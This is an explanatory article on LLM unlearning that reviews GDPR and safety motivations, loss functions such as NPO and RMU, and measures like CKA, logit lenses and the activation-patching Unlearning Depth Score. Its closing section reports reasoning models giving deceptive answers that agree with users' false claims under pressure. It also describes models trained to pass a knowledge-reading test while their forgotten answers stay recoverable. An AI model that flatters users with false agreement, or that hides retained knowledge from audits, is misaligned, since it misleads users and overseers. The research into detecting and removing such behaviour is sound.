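# Which layers of a language model unlearning changes, and which keep the knowledge

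## What is unlearning, and what are the layers it acts on?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on some of its data. Developers usually do this to large language models by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on a special objective so that it no longer gives certain answers. A language model is a stack of a few dozen layers, and this extra training may change some layers a lot and others hardly at all. The model can therefore stop giving an answer while some of its layers still contain the information.

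Privacy is the oldest reason for wanting to remove knowledge from a model. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their data, which is hard to do when a model can recite their details. Developers also face deadlines. In an example from *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), two requests arrive 31 days apart and the developer has 30 days to meet each, so it cannot wait and handle them together. Copyright holders have sued over training data, in cases including *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *Doe v. GitHub*. For safety, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want providers to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks before releasing a model to the public, so that users who get past the model's refusals still can't obtain it.

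The clean way to unlearn is to delete the unwanted data, called the forget set, and train the model again from scratch on the rest, called the retain set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define unlearning as successful when the unlearned model behaves like this retrained model. Retraining a large model for every request takes far too much compute, so fine-tuning methods try to get close to the same result with less.

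This definition concerns only behavior, and two models can give the same answers through quite different internal computations. None of a retrained model's layers ever learned from the forget set, but a model fine-tuned to unlearn it may still hold some of that knowledge in its layers.

Most large models have no retrained model to compare with. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which reviews more than 180 papers, adopts the looser goal that the model should no longer memorize the forget set and should preserve everything else. For hazardous knowledge, even the forget set is partly a guess, because nobody has a list of all the documents from which a model learned virology. Li and colleagues therefore train on a sample of PubMed papers (and of GitHub documents, for hacking) and rely on the forgetting to spread from the sample to the rest of the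 subject.

Most of the experiments use one of three benchmarks. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, then fine-tuned models on all the pairs. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The benchmark compares the result with a true retrained model, one fine-tuned only on the other authors.

The MUSE benchmark of Lee and colleagues uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Its six criteria include whether the model recites the text verbatim, whether it answers questions about the text, and whether an outsider can still detect that the text was in the training data.

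The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. A model without the knowledge should score about 25%, the rate for guessing among four options.

A model learns the TOFU facts in five passes of fine-tuning, whereas WMDP tests what a model picked up throughout its general training. The two kinds of knowledge may not sit in the same layers.

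### How a transformer gets from a question to an answer

A transformer, the architecture of the models in these studies, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through the layers, or blocks, one after another. The vector that a token has after a given block is its hidden state. Each block contains an attention part and a feed-forward part, the latter usually known as the MLP, for multilayer perceptron. In the notation of Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, one block does this:

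$$X^{\ell+1} = X^{\ell} + A^{\ell} + M^{\ell}$$

Apart from some normalization steps, the new state is the old state plus the attention output plus the MLP output. Only attention carries information from one token to another; the MLP works on each token separately. Because each block adds to the state and does not replace it, whatever an early block adds stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it.

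The unembedding, a single matrix after the last block, turns the final hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) writes this step as $V = WR + b$, where $R$ is the final hidden state and $V$ contains the logits. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities, from which the model picks its next token.

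Llama-2-7B, a common test model in this field, has 32 blocks, numbered 0 to 31. If we split the stack into thirds, the early layers are roughly 0 to 10, the middle layers 11 to 20 and the late layers 21 to 31.

The MLP needs a closer look, because much of the argument about unlearning turns on it. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading it as a memory. Its first matrix, $W_K$, consists of key vectors, and each key responds to some pattern in the incoming state. The strength of that response is a number, the coefficient. The second matrix, $W_V$, consists of value vectors, one per key, and the output of the MLP is the sum of the value vectors weighted by their coefficients:

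$$M = f(W_K x)\,W_V = m\,W_V = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

Here $x$ is the incoming state, $f$ a simple nonlinear function, $m$ the list of coefficients and $v_i$ the $i$-th value vector. On this reading, a key might respond to the name of a record label, while its value vector raises the scores of words that tend to follow such a name. A block usually has four times as many of these pairs as the hidden state has dimensions, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The MLP has three matrices in Llama models and two in older designs, and Hong and colleagues treat the first two of the three together as the keys.

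Value vectors are weights, so they are the same for every prompt. The model computes their coefficients for each token from the block's keys and the state that arrives from earlier blocks. Unlearning can therefore switch off a value vector in a late block by changing the output of earlier blocks, without changing any weights in the late block.

### One fact on its way through the layers

A language model that knows who owns Beats Music will continue the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced about 1,200 prompts like this through each of two models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), using only prompts that the model answered correctly.

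First, the MLPs of the early layers add many associations with the subject, "Beats Music", to the hidden state at its last token. Applying the unembedding to such a state before the final layer reveals these associations. For the subject "Iron Man", the state at layer 40 of GPT-2 gives high scores to "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark", although the prompt contains none of these words.

Meanwhile, attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The attention part of each block contains several units, called heads, that work in parallel. Somewhat later, in the middle-to-upper layers, heads at the last token use the relation to extract the right attribute from the enriched subject state, and "Apple" gets the highest score. Geva and colleagues saw heads do this in about 70% of the predictions.

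They tested the order of events by cutting connections. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject over a window of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35 to 45%, with the largest drop at earlier layers. Researchers disagree about how much these results show about where the fact is stored, as opposed to where it travels.

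Unlearning could break the chain in this example at several points. The early MLPs might no longer add "Apple" to the subject state, the attention heads might no longer fetch it, or the last blocks might receive it and lower its score. The model's answers would look the same in all three cases.

### Losses on the output

Fine-tuning works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. Most unlearning methods compute it from the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Ordinary training makes $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ small. Gradient ascent turns the sign around on the forget set and minimizes

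$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

which drives the probability of the old answer toward zero. The trouble is that this loss has no floor. A logarithm can fall forever, and the push on the weights does not fade once the answer is gone. Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon loses its other abilities as well and produces gibberish, a failure they name catastrophic collapse.

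Gradient difference adds a counterweight. With $L$ for the ordinary training loss, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = -L(\text{forget set}) + L(\text{retain set})$$

so that the model gets worse on one set and stays good on the other. In the TOFU experiments, Maini and colleagues drew one random retain example for every forget example, to keep the cost in proportion to the size of the forget set.

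They also tried a gentler option, which replaces each answer in the forget set with one of a hundred ways of saying "I don't know" and then trains in the ordinary way on the new pairs together with the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{idk}} = L(\text{retain set}) + L(\text{forget set with new answers})$$

This loss does not include the old answer, whose probability falls because the refusal replaces it. That replacement is enough to satisfy the objective.

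Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is the most widely tested repair of gradient ascent. It comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred answer and kept the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

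Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. If $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets, the gradient of NPO is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start of training, $r$ and the weight are both 1, so the two methods have the same gradient. As the old answer becomes less likely, $r$ and the weight shrink, so examples that the model has already unlearned contribute little to the gradient.

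The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly NPO reduces the weight on an answer as the answer becomes less likely. At 0.1, the value that Lee and colleagues use in MUSE, an answer whose probability has dropped a thousandfold still gets about two thirds of its original weight. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Even so, NPO is much more stable than gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, it moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly. On TOFU, it gave reasonable results when forgetting half the data, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

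### A loss on the hidden states

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, leaves the output alone. Li and colleagues pick one layer $\ell$ and compute the whole loss from the hidden states there. With $h_\ell(t)$ for the state of token $t$ in the model under training, and $h_\ell^{\text{orig}}(t)$ for its state in the original model, they minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\ell(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\ell(t) - h_\ell^{\text{orig}}(t) \rVert^2$$

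Here $u$ is a random unit vector, fixed throughout training. The constant $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set. The loss pulls every hidden state on hazardous text toward the same meaningless point and holds the states on harmless text where they were. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that if all the hazardous-text states reach that point, later layers get the same input whatever the question was.

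An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered hidden states on hazardous topics toward those of a novice in the subject. When Li and colleagues analyzed CUT, they found that the direction made no difference and that the gain came from making the hidden-state vectors longer, so they replaced the novice direction with a random one.

They searched from the third layer through the last for the best one and chose early layers. These were layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, which have 32 layers each, and layer 15 in Yi-34B, which has 60.

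### Which weights each method can change

An output-level loss depends on every weight in the model because every block contributes to the final scores. Its gradient can therefore change any weight, from the unembedding down to the first block. How much each block actually changes has to be measured. Developers also often limit which weights they train, for example by training only selected neurons, or by freezing the model and training small added matrices (LoRA). Qiu and colleagues stress that a developer can choose the loss and the weights independently. Two studies that both report on "NPO" may therefore have trained quite different parts of the network.

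RMU limits which layers can change much more tightly. The hidden state at layer $\ell$ depends only on the blocks up to $\ell$, so the blocks after $\ell$ get no gradient and keep their weights exactly. The developer can choose which layers below $\ell$ to train, and *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes the target layer and the trainable layers as separate, tunable settings. Li and colleagues found it enough to update only the MLPs in layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$. In Zephyr-7B these are layers 5, 6 and 7, so the other 29 blocks and all the attention weights are identical to those in the original model.

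A layer with unchanged weights can still produce different hidden states. Layer 20 of that model computes the same function as before, but its input may now be very different.

### "Shallow" in two senses, and the question about layers

The word "shallow" causes confusion in this literature. Some writers use it for position, with shallow layers near the input and deep ones near the output, and when Hong and colleagues write of "deeper layers" they mean this. Others use it for thoroughness. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, describe a string of studies that found unlearning to be "often shallow", in the sense that the removed knowledge is easy to recover. (They distrust part of that evidence, because some of the tests add a good deal of new information to the model along the way.)

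In the title of the online post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, "shallow" also refers to thoroughness. Because RMU acts on early layers, a reader can mistake the word for a description of position. Unlearning that changed only the last two blocks would be deep by position, but it might only hide the answer. It is safer to use "early" and "late" for position, and "superficial" for unlearning that changes the output while the knowledge stays recoverable.

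We therefore want to know whether an unlearning method changes the layers that hold the knowledge. A layer can hold knowledge in the sense that its hidden states contain it, or in the sense that its weights can still use it. Suppose a developer runs RMU on a model that knows who owns Beats Music. RMU scrambles the early states, and the hidden state halfway up may then contain nothing about Apple. But the attention heads above it still have their old weights, and they would probably still retrieve "Apple" if someone gave them the original model's hidden state from that point.

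Now suppose instead that a developer trains on the output, and that the training leaves the lower two thirds of the stack unchanged but alters the last blocks so that they make "Apple" less likely. The hidden state halfway up the stack still contains the full answer, but the later weights no longer carry it to the output. Both models fail the same quiz question, and only a measurement at a known layer inside the network can tell them apart.

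## How can one tell what unlearning did to a given layer?

To find out what unlearning did to a layer, researchers compare its hidden states before and after unlearning, try to read the answer from them, or feed them to a model and see what it produces. These tests measure different things, so a result from one is often weak evidence about the others. Unlearning can shift a layer's hidden states without removing information from them, and it can leave information in them that the rest of the model no longer uses.

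### Did the hidden states move?

The simplest comparison takes the hidden state $u$ of a token in the original model and the state $v$ of the same token in the unlearned model, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. But a few dimensions can determine the value. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each of 768 dimensions contributed to the cosine similarity of random pairs of tokens in four older language models. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of it. When they set dimensions to zero one at a time, the dimensions that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the model's predictions. Unlearning could therefore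 change much of what a model relies on for an answer while the cosine stays close to 1.

Averaging over tokens can make this worse. The experiments in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) at first gave a similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any two words, because one early token with very large activations dominated the average.

Large movements are also hard to interpret. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), a single typo rotated the hidden state at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, against a baseline of 34.6 degrees between different prompts. A typo removes nothing from the weights, so a rotation of that size after unlearning is not in itself evidence of forgetting. The paper reports angles in degrees because cosines make different angles look similar. The cosine is 0.985 at 10 degrees and 0.866 at 30 degrees, although the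 state has moved about three times as far.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole sets of states. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. Run $n$ texts through both models, stack the states from one layer into matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per text, and subtract the mean of each column. The usual linear version is then

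$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula is easier to understand in another form. $XX^\top$ is an $n \times n$ table of how similar each text is to each other text inside the first model, and $YY^\top$ is the same table for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It equals 1 when the same pairs of texts are close together in both models, to the same relative degree.

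Rotating all the states changes neither table, so CKA stays at 1. But the later blocks of a trained network depend on particular directions, as *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out, so they might not be able to use the rotated states. CKA can also fall sharply when almost nothing has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues prove in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022) that moving one point far enough from the rest drives CKA close to zero on a large sample, even if every other point is identical in the two models. Their theorem also covers moving a whole subset of points in one direction. RMU similarly moves the states of hazardous texts toward one distant target, so this shift alone could sharply lower CKA on a mixture of hazardous and harmless texts.

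When a model unlearns a single fact, the greater risk may be that CKA misses the change. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), which Davari and colleagues cite, found that removing the directions along which states vary least barely changes CKA, even when it makes a probe much less accurate. A single fact, such as one author's birthplace, probably accounts for very little of the variation in a layer.

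This kind of mismatch also occurs in unlearning. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, used an output-level loss to train LLaVA, a model that accepts text and images, to refuse harmful text requests. Harmful requests sent as images then succeeded 1% of the time, down from 86%. Yet CKA between the original and unlearned models on image inputs was still 0.95. CKA values have no intuitive unit, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns, so 0.95 does not mean that 95% of anything survived.

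### Can someone still read the answer?

The logit lens takes the hidden state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, applies the model's final normalization $\phi$, and multiplies by the unembedding $W_U$:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\phi(h_\ell)$$

If "Apple" ranks first at layer 20, the answer can be read from that layer. Geva and colleagues read the "Iron Man" states this way. The method needs no training, but it assumes that a middle layer uses the same directions for the same words as the last layer does. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measure, Don't Optimize* that unlearning can break this assumption by changing the geometry of the states without removing the association. If the answer doesn't appear, it may still be present in a form the unembedding cannot decode.

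Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, multiplies the state by a matrix that approximates what the later layers would do to it, averaged over ordinary text, and then applies the unembedding. They use the lens to compute a score called J-Access, which measures how often a forgotten name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at some middle-to-late layer while the model does not produce it.

Researchers can also train a probe on hidden states with known answers, sometimes to choose among options and sometimes to generate the answer as text. A probe can read an answer even if unlearning has changed how the layer represents it, but it may also do some of the computation that the model would otherwise have to do. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared how well three lenses identified the layer at which a model had finished forming an answer, using a patching experiment as the reference.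 The plain logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens and another fitted lens. They suspect that training lets a lens predict the word before the model has finished forming the answer. If a probe or fitted lens finds an answer at layer 10, the answer is in some sense present there, but the model may have no way to extract it.

Developers can also train a model to pass a reading test while it keeps what it needs to recover the forgotten answers. When Song and colleagues added a penalty on J-Access to the unlearning loss, the model's J-Access score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten answers that came back after brief further training rose from 28% to 39%.

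### Can a model use it? The donor objection

Activation patching replaces a hidden state during a run and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. In its best-known form, a researcher adds noise to the words "The Space Needle" in a prompt about where the building is, then restores the clean states one layer at a time to see which bring back "Seattle". For unlearning, one can patch between two models that read the same prompt.

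The obvious experiment is to put the original model's states into the unlearned model. If the unlearned model then gives the answer, that does not show that it had kept the knowledge and only lost access to it, because the original model's states may already contain the answer.

Kim and colleagues show that this objection is serious. They used a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on all the TOFU authors and a retrained model that had never seen 5% of them. While the retrained model was answering questions about the missing authors, they replaced its hidden state at the current token with the one from the full model. On its own, the retrained model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, since many words in an answer follow from the words before them. With the full model's hidden state, it predicted all of them. A model can thus output a fact it never learned if it receives a hidden state in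 which another model has already computed the answer.

Patching original states into an unlearned model tests whether its later weights can still output an answer that those states already contain, not whether the unlearned model's own states contain it. The retrained model is a good control. If patching in an original state from layer 10 restores the answer in the unlearned model but not in the retrained one, the unlearned model's later layers must have contributed something that the retrained model's later layers lack. Restoration experiments, which put parts of the original model back into an unlearned one, need this kind of control whenever the restored part may already carry the answer. Stitching experiments join the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. In those on RMU, the blocks above the edit are identical to the original model's, so they necessarily work on original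 states.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, reverse the experiment by putting the unlearned model's states into the original model, which is known to be able to decode the fact. If the original model still gives the answer, the transferred state may have contained it.

When patching in this direction, a recipient model that already contains the fact may produce it without information from the donor, a problem Kim and colleagues raise about earlier patching work. Lee, Kim and Jo deal with this by first measuring how much the original model produces when the donor has none of the knowledge.

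### The Unlearning Depth Score, step by step

Lee, Kim and Jo call their measure the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). They split each TOFU answer into an opening and the words that state the fact. In an answer about an author's genre, the opening might be "predominantly writes in the genre of" and the fact "Historical Fiction". They run the original model on the question and the true answer in one pass and record the log-probability $s_t$ it gives each of the fact's $T$ tokens.

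In stage 1, the donor is the retrained model. They take its hidden states after layer $\ell$, at the positions from which a model predicts the tokens of the fact, and put them into the original model at the same layer and positions. If $s_{t,\ell}^{(1)}$ is the log-probability after this patch, the average drop is

$$\Delta_\ell^{(1)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t - s_{t,\ell}^{(1)}\right)$$

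A large drop means the original model's state at this layer held something that the retrained model lacks and that the later layers could not replace. The drop is usually small in early layers because the patch doesn't change the original model's states for the author's name, so attention heads in later layers can still retrieve the fact from them.

A small drop may be noise, and dividing by it later would make the results unstable. Only layers with $\Delta_\ell^{(1)} > 0.05$ therefore count, meaning that the typical probability of a token falls by about 5% or more. On a 16-layer Llama model, an average of 10.9 layers pass this threshold. It excludes six of the 400 questions because they have no such layer, and a threshold of 0.10 would exclude 14.

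Stage 2 repeats the procedure with the unlearned model as donor, which gives a second drop, $\Delta_\ell^{(2)}$. The layer erasure ratio compares the two:

$$R_\ell = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta_\ell^{(2)}}{\Delta_\ell^{(1)}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The ratio is 1 if the unlearned model's state damages the answer as much as the state of a model that never learned it, and 0 if the original model can recover the answer as easily as before. The comparison already accounts for anything the original model can fill in by itself, because it can do the same in stage 1.

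The score for one question is the mean of these ratios over the layers that passed the threshold, weighted by the stage 1 drop:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{(1)} R_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{(1)}} = \frac{\sum_\ell \text{clip}\left(\Delta_\ell^{(2)},\,0,\,\Delta_\ell^{(1)}\right)}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{(1)}}$$

The second form follows because the weight cancels the denominator of the ratio. It shows that UDS is the damage done by the unlearned model's states as a share of the total damage that would be done by the states of a model that truly lacks the knowledge. The score for a whole model is the average over questions.

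### One answer, two verdicts

Lee, Kim and Jo work through a question whose answer is "historical fiction". For unlearning, they use IdkDPO, an output-level method that applies direct preference optimization with "I don't know" as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one. For comparison, they compute a logit-lens score with the same two-stage procedure, but decode each state directly with the original model's unembedding, skipping the layers in between.

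| Layer | Stage 1 drop (patching) | Stage 2 drop (patching) | Erasure ratio (patching) | Erasure ratio (logit lens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | below threshold | – | – | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Score over all counted layers | | | 0.209 | 0.801 |

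One can approximate the patching score from the table. The stage 1 drops add up to 4.249, and the stage 2 drops, with the negative one set to zero, add up to 0.862. Dividing the stage 2 total by the stage 1 total gives about 0.203. The published score of 0.209 also includes the layers between those listed.

When the original model's remaining layers process the retrained model's layer-13 state, the typical probability of an answer token falls to about 27% of its former value. With the unlearned model's state, it falls only to about 74%, so the original model can clearly still get the answer from that state. The logit lens, which decodes the layer-13 state directly, gives the opposite result. The answer loses 0.926 in log-probability in the retrained model but 2.465 in the unlearned one. This would mean that the unlearned model knows less than a model that never saw the fact, which makes more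 sense if unlearning shifted the state than if it removed the answer from it. Lee, Kim and Jo conclude that the fixed unembedding fails on the shifted states, whereas the original model's remaining layers can bring them back into a usable form.

The two measures necessarily agree exactly at layer 15 because it is the last layer, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after it.

The erasure ratio rises toward the late layers, from 0 at layer 7 to about a quarter at layer 15, with a slight dip at layer 11. Even at layer 15, most of the answer is intact, which seems odd for a model trained to say that it doesn't know. This may be partly because the test supplies the opening of the answer. A model can learn to start with "I don't know" and still finish "writes in the genre of" correctly when it is given those words.

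In this example, the weights also make the late layers dominate the score, because the stage 1 drop is more than thirty times as large at layer 15 as at layer 7. An unlearning method that erased the answer completely at layers 13 and 15 but left it fully intact at layers 7, 9 and 11 would still score 0.71 over these five layers. A model can therefore have a fairly high UDS even if the knowledge survives through its whole middle.

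### How well does UDS tell models apart?

Lee, Kim and Jo compared UDS with 19 other measures on the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using the TOFU task of forgetting 20 authors. They first tested how well each measure separates 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it. They call this score faithfulness. It is the probability that a measure correctly orders a random pair of models, one from each group, so guessing would score 0.5.

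UDS scored 0.971 and the logit lens 0.927. A measure based on Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight, scored 0.712, and CKA scored 0.648. The best measure that uses only outputs was the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers and scored 0.947. The test somewhat favors UDS, because UDS is scaled against a retrained model and half of the test models also never saw the forget set. But the CKA, Fisher and logit-lens scores use the same retrained model as a reference, so this advantage cannot explain why UDS scored higher than they did.

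Next, they made 150 unlearned models with 8 methods and a range of settings, and tested whether each measure stayed stable when they compressed a model's weights to 4 bits or trained the model on the forget set again for one pass. A score of 1 means perfectly stable, and for relearning the ideal is to change only as much as the retrained model does. UDS scored 0.968 for compression and 0.900 for relearning, while the logit lens scored 0.959 and 0.812. CKA hardly reacted to compression, but it scored 0.013 for relearning because even brief training shifted the overall geometry. The truth ratio scored only 0.234 for relearning, although it had separated the first two groups very well.

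Song and colleagues provide an outside check on UDS, although on the same benchmark. Their J-Access score, which uses vocabulary readouts instead of patching, had a rank correlation of −0.72 with UDS. A negative correlation is expected because a high J-Access means that knowledge remains, while a high UDS means that it is gone. The correlation does not show that either score is reliable for a single fact, and J-Access was no better than chance at predicting which answers would return after further training.

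### What the scores look like

A UDS of 0.77 best separated models that had seen the forget set from models that had not. Lee, Kim and Jo chose one configuration of each of eight unlearning methods by its results on memorization, privacy and general usefulness, without looking at UDS. Only two of the eight scored above 0.77.

| Method | What the training does | UDS |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | copies the model's own output after lowering the correct token's score | 0.871 |
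| AltPO | prefers a plausible alternative answer to the true one | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | NPO without the original model as reference, adjusted for answer length | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | prefers "I don't know" to the true answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | pushes hidden states at one layer toward a random target | 0.667 |
| NPO | lowers the true answer's probability relative to the original model | 0.619 |
| Gradient difference | raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set | 0.515 |
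| IdkNLL | trains on "I don't know" in the ordinary way | 0.251 |

These results don't reliably rank the methods, because how hard and how long someone trains can matter more than which loss they use. When Lee, Kim and Jo included UDS in the choice of settings, the learning rate chosen for NPO rose and NPO gained 0.199. Song and colleagues report RMU configurations with scores of 0.17 and 0.99, and gradient-difference configurations with 0.34 and 0.97.

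Although UNDIAL ranked first, it scored only 0.091 on a group of tests that check whether an outsider could tell from a model's outputs what it had trained on, where 1 means no difference from the retrained model. Its hidden states may no longer contain the answers, but its outputs still differ from those of a model that never trained on them.

Scores also differ between questions within one model. In an IdkNLL model with an overall score of 0.076, yes/no questions averaged 0.624, while names, book titles, biographical details and descriptions all stayed below 0.05. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" is a kind of denial of "Yes", and so changes the layers that encode "Yes", but is unrelated in meaning to someone's name.

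Their set-up does not rule out a more mundane explanation. In a yes/no answer the fact is the first word, so there is no opening to supply, and the model is tested at the point where it was trained to say "I don't know". In their examples of the other types, the model gets a correct opening such as "The author's full name is", so it is already past the point where it would have refused. The yes/no average also rests on only 21 of the 361 questions. Scoring the other types from the first word of the answer would help to decide between the two explanations.

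### Where the evidence for UDS is thin

Nearly all of these results come from one model with about a billion parameters and concern invented authors that it learned about in fine-tuning. Lee, Kim and Jo checked the scale on models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Models that had never seen half of the forget set scored 0.496, 0.482 and 0.455, close to the ideal 0.5. But those models differed in how much data they were trained on, and none had undergone unlearning. The measure also works on short factual phrases, and nobody has shown how to apply it to a long explanation of a laboratory procedure, the sort of knowledge WMDP covers.

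Stage 1 needs a retrained model, and for most real models none exists. Stage 2 can run alone, averaged over all layers, and it ranks the 150 unlearned models in almost the same order as both stages together, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But without stage 1 there is no scale, so the scores can show that one model has lost more than another but not whether either has lost enough.

Because the ratio is clipped at 1, it can't distinguish perfect unlearning from overshooting, where the unlearned model's states are so scrambled that they harm the answer more than an ignorant model's would. This matters especially for RMU, which is designed to scramble states. Lee, Kim and Jo advise checking a model's general abilities alongside its UDS.

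UDS also measures only what the hidden states contain. The original model's later layers process those states, so the unlearned model's own later layers don't affect the score. A model unlearned with RMU could therefore score close to 1 even if its later weights could still use the fact. An answer missing at layer 11 also doesn't mean that training changed block 11, since the change that removed it could be in block 2.

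## Which layers change when the loss is applied to the output?

An output-level loss can change every weight in a model, but in most measurements the hidden states change a lot in the late layers and hardly at all in the early and middle ones. Researchers have found this in models trained to forget invented authors, in models that also take images as input, and to some extent in code models trained to forget outdated functions. It is less clear which weights cause these changes, because a late hidden state includes the effects of every block before it.

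### How far the hidden states move

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 blocks, on TOFU's authors and then trained it with DPO to refuse questions about two of them. In English, the model's score for correct answers about those two authors fell from 93 to about 3 out of 100. The researchers gave the same questions to the model before and after unlearning and compared the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. The cosine similarity stayed very high through the first two-thirds of the layers and then dropped sharply. All five languages showed this pattern, although Chinese had a slightly larger drop in the earlier layers.

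Cosine similarities in these models are high even between unrelated questions, so Xiang and colleagues rely on the trend across layers, not the absolute values. They also compared the unlearned model with the base model, which had never seen any TOFU author. The unlearned model's hidden states were about as far from the base model's as the fine-tuned model's had been. This is weaker evidence that unlearning failed than it seems, because the proper reference is a model fine-tuned on only the other 198 authors, which would also differ from the base model.

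Balaji and colleagues found a similar profile with a different loss and measure. Their loss combines gradient ascent on harmful answers, ordinary training on a refusal, and a penalty for changing the model's output on harmless inputs. They applied it to three models that accept text and images: LLaVA-1.5-7B, InstructBLIP-7B and IDEFICS-9B. For each, they computed CKA between the original and unlearned versions on 100 inputs each of harmful text, harmful images, safe text and safe images. CKA stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and fell sharply in the final ones. It fell most for harmful inputs of the type used in training, such as harmful images after unlearning from images. The drop was earliest and largest in InstructBLIP, starting at around layer 20 of 32.

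The pattern also appears when the target is a habit and the model should keep its knowledge. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied two 64-layer reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Both models often agreed with a user's false claim when the system prompt told them to please the user, even if they answered the same question correctly without that pressure. Tang and Khanna used an output-level loss to train each model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without it. The rate of deceptive answers fell from 66.6% to 0.7% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in the DeepSeek model.

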